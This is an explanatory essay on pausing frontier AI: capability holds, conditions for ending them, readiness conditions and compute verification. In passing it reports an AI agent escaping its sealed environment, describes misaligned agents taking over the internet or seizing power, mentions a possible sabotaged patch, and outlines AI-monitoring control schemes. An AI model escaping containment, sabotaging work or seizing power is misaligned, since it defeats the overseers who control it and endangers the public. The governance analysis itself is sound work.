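# Societal, governance and defensive readiness as conditions for resuming AI scaling

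## What is a hold on AI capability, and what could end it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models from a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To make one, a company starts with pretraining, which runs a program over an enormous body of text and adjusts its huge number of internal values (its weights) until it predicts each next word well. Further training then enables the model to answer questions, write software or work through a long task alone.

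Scaling means making AI systems more capable by training them with more computing power, more data and better methods. Computing power is measured by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

A capability hold is a period in which companies or governments deliberately keep the most capable AI systems at or below a set level of ability. People could still use existing AI, and developers could still make it cheaper or safer. A hold is therefore milder than a ban on AI but stricter than what AI companies now call pacing, which limits how fast capability grows without capping it.

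Some proposals go further than this kind of hold. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, describe a global "Halt" on frontier AI that covers both the development and use of dangerous systems. The Halt would start as a pause of months to years, because the infrastructure for a longer one would not be ready immediately, and would then become a moratorium that might last decades.

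### What a hold would restrict

Nobody can set a model's capability directly, so a hold has to restrict something that tracks it, most commonly training compute. Barnett and Scher say compute is practical to restrict because frontier training takes many specialised chips, large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and the supply chain that produces them is concentrated. An agreement could cap the number of operations in any one training run.

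In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes as a working case that the NATO states and China have signed a compute limit, and points out that AI would keep improving under it. This would happen even if the limit were below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation. If researchers halved the operations needed for a given result each year, then after three years a training run at the unchanged limit would match a run eight times as large using the old methods. Anyone who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research that makes training more efficient.

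The second main approach is to restrict research. Developers use a lot of computing power on experiments, so a cap on compute for AI research would limit how many they could run. A gentler tool is a waiting period. For a set number of days after training a new frontier model, its developer may not use that model to help build better ones. This is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models. A waiting period on its own would slow the growth of AI capability but wouldn't hold it at a fixed level.

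Governments or companies could also test finished models and forbid any that score above a line. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, is a proposal in this spirit. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and calls for limits on how far such AI may exceed people. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, the company suggests perplexity as the shared measure. For a text of $N$ words, perplexity is

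$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word before seeing it. (Strictly, models work with fragments of words.) A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among ten words, so a lower score is better. The attraction is a single number that every developer can compute on the same text. How well that number tracks danger is less clear. Skill at predicting text doesn't directly reveal whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it would resist correction.

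Advocates of slowing AI disagree about which of these to use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is drawn to blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, prefers caps on research compute in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but given the state of the science of risk assessment, he expects that every such decision would depend on contested judgement calls.

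### Where the level would sit

The case for holding AI at a middle level of capability, instead of stopping or carrying on, depends on when AI gains two abilities. It may become good enough at research to speed up work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and on ways of monitoring and controlling AI. It may also become able to cause, or help someone cause, a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. If AI becomes useful for safety research well before it becomes that dangerous, it would make sense to stop for a while between those two points and use the systems for that research.

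Barnett and Scher's list of outcomes to avoid illustrates what "could not recover" might mean: an AI system takes control in pursuit of its own goals, with human extinction the likely result; someone uses AI to build a biological weapon; great powers go to war over AI; or a worldwide authoritarian regime becomes so stable that nobody can remove it. After some of these, there might be nobody able to find the fault and fix the next version, as people do after an ordinary engineering failure. Below the dangerous level, researchers can still make mistakes with real systems and learn from them.

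No one has established whether that stretch exists or how wide it is. An AI system that speeds up safety research can probably speed up other AI research too, which would bring the dangerous level closer. A hold at the useful level would then need rules about how developers use their models as well as which models they train. Deciding where to halt is also hard. Barnett and Scher think that a halt that comes too late fails completely, but that false alarms also do serious harm. They leave how to balance the two as an open research question.

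People also disagree about how long the safety work would take. Lifland's group thinks getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and finds the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says the right choices can make the risks very small.

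### Loosening a hold and ending it

An exit condition is something that must be true before the parties loosen or end a hold. Finke calls it a "relaxation condition" if meeting it allows the parties to raise the limit, and a "termination condition" if meeting it ends the agreement for good.

To loosen a compute limit, the parties agree that some condition now holds and raise the ceiling by a set amount. Developers then train models up to the new ceiling, and everyone waits for the next condition to be met. This is a staged ceiling, the arrangement Finke has in mind. Loosening and ending are hard to tell apart when the ceiling is very high, since a ceiling that nobody can reach amounts to no ceiling. In practice, parties that loosen a hold keep a limit, a way of checking it and another decision ahead of them, all of which they would have to renegotiate if they had ended the hold and the new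 models turned out worse than they expected.

A hold can also end without anyone meeting its conditions. The agreement may contain a sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it. A country may also decide to leave while the danger remains. Finke advises designing the agreement so that parties are more likely to leave because it has achieved its purpose, and less likely to leave early.

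### Conditions on the AI and conditions on the world around it

A technical condition is an exit condition about the AI systems themselves. It might require evidence that developers can align a more capable model, or keep it under control even if it is misaligned. Finke discusses another possibility, a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs.

A readiness condition is an exit condition about the world outside the AI system. By analogy, a nuclear power station needs a sound reactor design, which engineers can check from drawings and tests. It also needs an inspectorate with the authority to shut it down and an evacuation plan for nearby towns, both of which could be missing even if the reactor were faultless.

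For AI, the readiness conditions at issue are of four kinds:

- **International agreement:** the countries able to build frontier AI have settled the rules for developing it further, and each can check that the others are keeping them.
- **State capacity:** governments can in practice learn what AI developers are doing, decide what to do about it, and enforce the decision.
- **Defences:** health systems and the people who run computer networks could contain a pandemic or a cyberattack that someone had mounted with the help of more capable AI.
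- **Spread of power:** enough independent institutions keep real power that no company, government or small group could use more capable AI to escape everyone else's control.

Existing proposals separate technical conditions from readiness conditions in different ways, and often don't separate them at all. Barnett and Scher would keep their Halt until there are robust solutions to the technical problems of making powerful AI safe, which is a very demanding technical condition. Finke uses "preparedness" to cover both safety research and society's resilience to cyberattacks and economic upheaval, so a preparedness condition could be technical, about readiness, or both. OpenAI's plan is also mixed. Its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is mostly a fact about the models and the tools for studying them. But Altman also wants the limits to rise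 "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*), which is a condition on people.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No general hold exists. No treaty, law or industry agreement keeps frontier AI at or below a set level of ability.

The nearest thing to a joint commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that its safety commitments are voluntary, and Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" for them. OpenAI's November proposal would go further if other developers adopted it, but Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be set, who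 would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Companies that tried to settle these questions among themselves might also face problems under competition law, a risk that Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* raised.

Individual companies have slowed down on their own. Constantin reports that OpenAI, by its own account, temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after one of its agents got out of its sealed environment. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Its main purpose was to gain time to improve the security around the model's weights and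 the model's alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's existing models stay on sale and that it has moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety projects.

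Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may well be right about the setback to Anthropic, but in the AI Futures Project's modelling, which Lifland reports, the six weeks delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The gap between six weeks and a few days makes more sense given that Anthropic has only delayed the start of one training run. Its research and development continues in the meantime, so the eventual run can benefit from what the company learns. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Although this delay is much shorter, it would have a larger effect if the company kept it up. Lifland's group estimates that it would push back the full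 automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are all medians from an uncertain model, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than any single number.

A company's delay also differs in kind from an agreed hold. Anthropic's decision binds nobody else, so its rivals can train whatever they like. Barnett and Scher expect that even a halt by the whole United States would not be stable for long, because other countries would eventually catch up. Outsiders also have little means of checking how much a delay changes. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Under an agreed hold, several developers or countries would accept the same limit, someone other than the developer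 would check it, and no single party could declare the exit condition met, whereas Anthropic can start its training run in January once it decides that it has reached its own standard.

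## Should ending a hold depend on society's readiness as well as on safe AI?

Most people who want to slow or halt frontier AI hope for changes in the wider world, as well as progress in alignment, before development proceeds at full speed. They disagree about which changes matter and about whether to set a readiness condition, which would keep a hold in place until those changes happen.

### Who asks for what

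The best-known demand is a single sentence from October 2025, published in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Public buy-in is the readiness condition, since scientific consensus is a technical condition about the AI itself, but the sentence doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or which countries' publics count. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The polling shows strong support for the ban, but not whether the same people would accept superintelligence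 once scientists had agreed that it was safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Like Barnett and Scher's plan for a Halt, it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it is more specific about what the conditions for lifting restrictions might include. The technical conditions are a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, and an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. The readiness conditions are strong controls on misuse and proliferation (the spread of dangerous systems to more hands), and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment, concentration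 of power, geopolitical instability and misuse. The paper leaves the details open to debate.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes banning the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed. Even then, it would allow people to build such systems only under "strong democratic control", because it considers superintelligence too powerful for one company or country to control. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, the ban would never end. Frontier models passed GPT-4's level long ago, so the proposal would now set the limit below current models instead of at their level.

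AI companies have moved towards the idea that society needs time, but they haven't committed to conditions. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates this to 4 June 2026 and describes it as the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated way to pause. Favaro and Clark say a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify these themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new levels of capability. In the same month, according to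 Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei's two essays set out the main alternative to a hold. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that pacing means making sure companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Companies would keep training new models throughout. He proposes three steps: evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much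 about alignment. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He also sees time for public debate as a benefit, but he doesn't make going on conditional on the outcome of that debate.

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation for pacing AI, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying out, but lasting 60 to 90 days. He gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe the third, so his one condition for halting is technical.

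Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

### The timetable of Plan A

Lifland and his colleagues describe a slowdown in AI development in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that they call Plan A. They recommend its policies but do not predict that governments will adopt them. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes.

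In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and each inspects the other's AI data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who wrote part of the scenario, outlines what follows. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause AI progress at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of AIs at that level then work on alignment and most of humanity's other problems. Around 2040, once people are very sure the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence arrives soon after.

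The last step comes quickly mostly for the sake of the story. If the AIs reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure, the post's author would wait until then. If alignment remains unsolved, the parties can extend the mid-2030s pause indefinitely, according to the summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

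The condition for leaving the mid-2030s pause is therefore technical. Plan A deals with readiness mostly through rules that apply while AI capabilities are rising. Developers publish their frontier research, many companies in many countries reach a similar level, and if the deal breaks down, the computing power that countries have built since the deal is destroyed. Kokotajlo lists five problems with superintelligence: misuse, job losses, a third world war, concentration of power and loss of control. Alignment research addresses loss of control, and the rules are largely meant to address the other four. A readiness condition would also require the two governments to confirm that power had in fact spread before raising the ceiling again, rather than assume the rules had spread it.

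Much of the upheaval in the scenario also comes before superintelligence. Annual output growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. If that is even roughly right, some readiness conditions should be met before AI begins its climb to the level of top human experts. Most jobs would already be gone if countries waited until the mid-2030s pause to consider employment.

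The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### The argument for readiness conditions

Scher and colleagues, Kokotajlo's group and others each give parts of one argument. Put together, it runs:

1. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still help that owner to attack people, win a war or seize power.
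2. Nobody can undo some of these harms.
3. The institutions and defences that would prevent them take years to build.
4. If scaling continues at its present pace, AI able to cause these harms will arrive before the institutions and defences do.
5. So developers should hold AI back until the institutions and defences are in place.

If "aligned" just means obedient, an aligned AI can clearly do great harm. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company aligned its superintelligent AIs, a tiny group, or perhaps one person, would control the world's only army of them for some months. Scher and colleagues put the number of people in control at between one and ten. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* raises another problem, which is that one friendly AI doesn't necessarily stop unfriendly ones.

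AI that refuses harmful orders, including its owner's, could prevent misuse only if every company and state able to build such a system installed these safeguards and kept them on, which depends on conditions outside the AI. Amodei argues that whether anyone can misuse a system depends on its developer's safeguards, and an AI that reliably refused to help with a coup would be a poor tool for one. But somebody has to choose the system's values and could train another version without them, and one developer's safeguards don't bind other developers.

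Some harms are irreversible, but fewer than it may seem. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive economic collapse, war, biological attack and AI-enabled oppression, and that the greater and more irreversible risk comes from AI that takes power for itself. Barnett and Scher, at the same institute, list biological weapons, war and dictatorship among the harms from which humanity might not recover. The difference is partly about what counts as recovery. After a pandemic that killed several hundred million people, the survivors could rebuild and improve their defences, but the loss of life would be permanent, and for most purposes that seems bad enough to count as irreversible.

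Other harms look more recoverable. Amodei worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but people could eventually clean up the machines. Job losses are mostly recoverable because a government can tax and redistribute. But Kokotajlo worries that people whose work nobody needs may lose their influence over governments and then be unable to demand that redistribution. If he's right, the irreversible harm from mass unemployment would be this loss of political power.

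Most of the institutions and defences people want would take years to build, and trust and law account for more of that time than engineering does. Favaro and Clark note that governments needed decades to build the infrastructure and trust behind earlier verification systems, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Some pieces would come much faster. *Introducing Plan A* expects the devices for monitoring data centres to take one or two years, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

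The argument depends mostly on the claim that dangerous AI will arrive before society is ready. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone now doubles about every four months, and put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Suppose a country needs three years to set up a competent regulator. After nine doublings in that time, AI systems could do about 6,000 hours of work alone, or roughly three working years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the figure would still be more than ten working weeks. Trends like this can change, and task length is an imperfect guide to danger. But the systems the regulator was designed for would probably be out of date by the time it opened.

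Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a hold is a good way to gain time to build the defences. Two alternatives are to let stronger AI build them and to build them through ordinary policy while scaling continues.

### Could stronger AI build the defences sooner?

If an aligned AI could design vaccines, secure the world's software and help diplomats draft treaties, then holding it back would delay these protections along with the dangers. Amodei thinks AI systems are likely to be among our best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. On this view, people who want society to be ready should want alignment solved and scaling to continue.

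In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, and bring a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. They accept that people can leave many of the resulting problems to later AI, which will be better at solving them, and that working on those problems now would be a waste. Other problems can't wait, either because they arrive before the AI that could help, or because the chance to deal with them closes early. For example, countries may accept fair terms for sharing power or resources while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual leader would have much less reason to sign.

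Concentration of power is the clearest case of a problem to settle before AI becomes more capable. More capable AI would first help whoever controls it. Using it to curb its owner's excessive power would mean relying on the owner to ask for a solution and carry it out.

Scher and colleagues expect that people may eventually be able to harden all critical computer systems, but that there will probably be a period when AI can attack those systems and hasn't yet secured them. An aligned AI at a careful company wouldn't prevent this, because even if it can find the flaws in a hospital's network, the hospital still has to install the fixes.

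How much would stronger AI help with that kind of work? Favaro and Clark refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a job. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose that finding a software flaw and writing the fix takes half the time, and testing and installing the fix takes the other half. AI that does the first half ten times faster makes the whole job 1.8 times faster. AI that does it a thousand times faster makes the whole job only 2.0 times faster, so the weaker system provides nearly all of the gain. These proportions are invented, but Anthropic found a similar pattern in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. In the first weeks, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws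 to patching them.

A good counterargument is that stronger AI might enlarge $p$ as well as $s$, by testing and installing fixes itself or by running factories, which would make the gains much larger. But other bottlenecks would remain. As Favaro and Clark put it, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates.

### Building protective technology first

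The usual answer to the case for speed is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect people from them, so that the protections arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this differential technological development. A capability hold would be a strong version of it. Developers would stop building more capable AI, and governments and companies would use the AI they already had to write software patches, detect new diseases early, make protective equipment and build devices for checking compliance with treaties.

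Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is some evidence that this could work, since even a model that developers have already surpassed can produce more defensive work than people can put into practice. Favaro and Clark think AI would still bring major changes if it were frozen at its mid-2026 level. Similarly, Kokotajlo thinks it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite.

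During a hold, the best models would stop improving, but the abilities they already have would keep spreading to more people, so the threat would still grow. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the best models. The adaptation buffer, which is the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its becoming widely available, would therefore keep running out for abilities the best models already have. Defenders would gain extra time only against abilities beyond those, so they would have reason to start with the dangers that current models already pose.

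People would also need to trust the AI that does the work, since a misaligned system might leave a flaw in a patch it wrote. Plan A relies mainly on control to deal with this. The AIs work in sealed data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and human monitors look at anything suspicious. Outsiders can test some protective work, such as an air filter or a short piece of software, without trusting whoever made it. Advice on how to share power would be harder to check.

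AI held at a lower level would be safer but less helpful. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, which is one reason Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts before its long pause. Some defences may also need AI above the current ceiling. If so, raising the ceiling in stages would make more sense than waiting for inventions that AI held at the current level can't produce.

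Scher and colleagues have a more pessimistic objection. They think superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to enable at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too difficult to defend against, possibly biological weapons. They therefore argue that defensive technology can't replace a halt. Their prediction is also a problem for readiness conditions, because a hold that lasted until defences could stop every possible attack would never end. A workable condition would have to name particular attacks and, for those that nobody could defend against, rely on preventing people from getting the means to carry them out.

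### Would ordinary policy be enough?

Governments already manage dangerous technologies with licences, inspections, lawsuits and public spending, mostly without halting them. Anthropic proposes a similar approach for AI. It would require developers of the most capable models to test for serious risks, engage independent evaluators, and disclose their risk assessments and safety incidents. It also proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, would also let the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

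Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. This is easy to see for the largest harms, since a court can make a company pay only after the damage is done, and only as much as the company has.

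Ordinary policy and a readiness condition call for building nearly the same things, but they differ in what happens when the work is late. Under ordinary policy, a company whose next model passes its tests can go ahead while the stockpile of protective equipment is still unfunded, whereas a readiness condition would make it wait. If people can correct the resulting harm, being late causes some avoidable damage before the rules improve. The case for a hold is much stronger when they can't correct it, because being late even once is enough to cause lasting damage.

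Ordinary policy does have a practical advantage, because governments can start on it now, one country at a time, without a treaty. The two approaches may also be more similar than they look. Whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe depends partly on how well the rest of the world can defend itself, so a regulator with the power to block models could refuse one today that it would allow once hospitals had better defences. That would be a readiness condition inside ordinary law, although it would bind only the developers within that regulator's jurisdiction.

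### Do extra conditions weaken the case for a hold?

Some supporters of a hold might still want its end to depend only on safe AI. A hold demands a lot of companies and governments, and the simplest justification for it is that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI. Each additional condition gives opponents another reason to think that the safety argument is a pretext, and gives each party another way to keep the hold from ending. The list of conditions can also grow very long. Elmore's *Pause World* lists questions that people could study during a pause, including whether they could live on income from AI without losing meaning and purpose, and whether it is ethical to use AI that may be sentient. These are serious questions, but people have argued about what gives life meaning for thousands of years without settling it, so a hold that depended on the answer would be permanent.

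Yet the wider problems may be why some parties agree to a hold. Scher and colleagues note that people may support a halt even if they aren't worried about misalignment. In Plan A, China agrees partly because AI is disrupting its society and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. A government that considers loss of control far-fetched may still fear a rival with much stronger AI. But the exit conditions don't have to include every country's reasons for joining. China could join for the sake of a tie even if the agreement had a short list of exit conditions that didn't mention its economic worries.

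Some people who favour strict safety rules for AI companies object to democratic conditions because they don't trust the median voter to judge whether more scaling is safe. They would rather have rigorous technical standards. Such standards do seem the better way to judge how likely a system is to fail, but engineers have no special authority over how much risk everybody should accept. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe in a world that has adopted his preferred plan. If a similar risk remained when the engineers had finished, someone would have to decide whether it was acceptable, and the people who would bear it have a strong claim to take part in that decision.

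### A test for each condition

These arguments suggest a way to keep the list of conditions short. For each candidate, the parties to a hold could ask whether scaling makes the problem worse, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether people can build the remedy at the held level of AI. If scaling doesn't make the problem worse, a hold won't help with it. If people can repair the harm, ordinary policy can probably handle it. If the remedy needs stronger AI, the hold would prevent the condition from being met. The table gives a first judgement on the main candidates.

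| Candidate condition | Does scaling make the problem worse? | Is the harm irreversible? | Can people build the remedy at the held level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement on further scaling | Yes: a bigger prize makes racing more tempting | Yes, if a race ends in major war or loss of control | Yes: mostly diplomacy and monitoring devices |
| Governments able to oversee stronger AI | Yes: there is more to understand and less time | Indirectly, since weak oversight lets other harms through | Yes: mostly staff, legal powers and practice |
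| Defences against pandemics | Yes, if models make pathogens easier to design | Yes for the dead, and perhaps for civilisation | Largely, though some medicines may need better AI |
| Defences against cyberattacks | Yes, though AI also helps defenders | Usually not | Largely: the bottleneck is installing fixes |
| Power spread among independent institutions | Yes | Yes, if a regime or company becomes impossible to remove | In principle, but those who hold power may resist |
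| Income for people who lose their jobs to AI | Yes | Mostly not, while voters keep their influence | Yes: taxes and payments |

International agreement and the spread of power are the strongest candidates for conditions on ending a hold, and the case for pandemic defences is nearly as strong. Support for displaced workers matters a great deal, but it is a weaker candidate because most of the harm it addresses is reversible. The exception is the loss of political influence, which already belongs under the spread of power.

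Cyber defence is harder to classify. Most cyberattacks do repairable damage, which would make defending against them a matter for ordinary policy. But attackers could also steal a frontier model's weights, and nobody could take back the copies. Attacks on power grids or hospitals could kill people. It would be reasonable to limit the condition to defending the most critical systems, including AI developers' own, and leave the rest to ordinary security work.

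Public buy-in doesn't fit the test because it doesn't remedy a particular harm. The case for it rests on people's right to a say over the risks they bear, so it would have to be judged on that basis. Public buy-in would also need a definition that someone could apply, such as a vote of national legislatures.

If a remedy needs AI above the ceiling, the parties might still be able to get it without ending the hold. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe AI built for specific applications from the restrictions they propose. A system that can design vaccines but can't write software or plan a campaign could then exceed the general ceiling in vaccine design. Since such a tool might also help design pathogens, the parties would have to judge each exemption by the same three questions.

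## What international agreement would be needed before scaling resumes?

Countries that want to hold AI at a fixed level and later move past it have to agree on both a limit and a way of raising it. Most of the published detail is about the limit. The exit condition depends more on the way of raising it, because a treaty with only a limit would leave the parties without a plan once they decided that stronger AI was safe to build, and they would probably go back to racing.

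### Why resuming is harder to agree on than stopping

During a hold, every party follows the same simple rule of training nothing above a set limit. To resume scaling, the parties must agree on a new limit, when it takes effect, who may train up to it, and what the others may do if one of them scales further or sooner than agreed.

Setting the new limit is partly a technical job. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise a compute limit using broad capability tests. The panel would lower the limit when a developer reaches a given score with less computation than anyone needed before. Although the paper proposes the tests for lowering the limit, they could also give a rough idea of how much capability a higher one would allow. The choice of unit is more political. A limit in FLOP favours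 the country with better algorithms, since it gets a stronger model from the same computation, while a limit on measured capability favours the country with more chips, since it can run more copies of an equally capable model.

The country in front will also usually want to resume scaling early, while the country behind will want time to catch up. If both have to consent to each increase in scale, either can refuse until it gets an unrelated concession, such as lower tariffs.

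Proposals also differ on who may build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues envision a single globally monitored project. Under Plan A, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train models in monitored data centres. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries as observers without a full vote, who follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

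Running ahead also becomes easier once scaling resumes. During a hold, any large training run is a violation, but afterwards inspectors have to tell a run at the ceiling from one somewhat above it. A country that decides to cheat would already have the staff and data centres for large runs. Scher and colleagues worry even during a hold about "breakout time", meaning how long a country would need to run ahead. If governments dismantled the world's AI chips and chip factories, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they accept a shorter warning.

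Their enforcement begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the offending project. Plan A relies on deterrence: new data centres would be built where the rival could destroy them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that this would mean Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and thinks it could backfire. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons would survive a first strike. These data centres wouldn't survive one, so in a crisis or a false alarm each side would have a reason to act first.

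### How inspectors would check a limit

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how to check what AI developers are doing, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took about four and five times the proposed limit, respectively. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

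A rough calculation shows how these numbers fit together. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of $C$ FLOP on $n$ chips then takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times 4 \times 10^{14}}\ \text{seconds}$$

An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

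Inspectors would start by finding the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity-use data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which another party can request at suspicious sites. They reject two easier options. Voluntary registration would fail because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Counting only new chips would also fail. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

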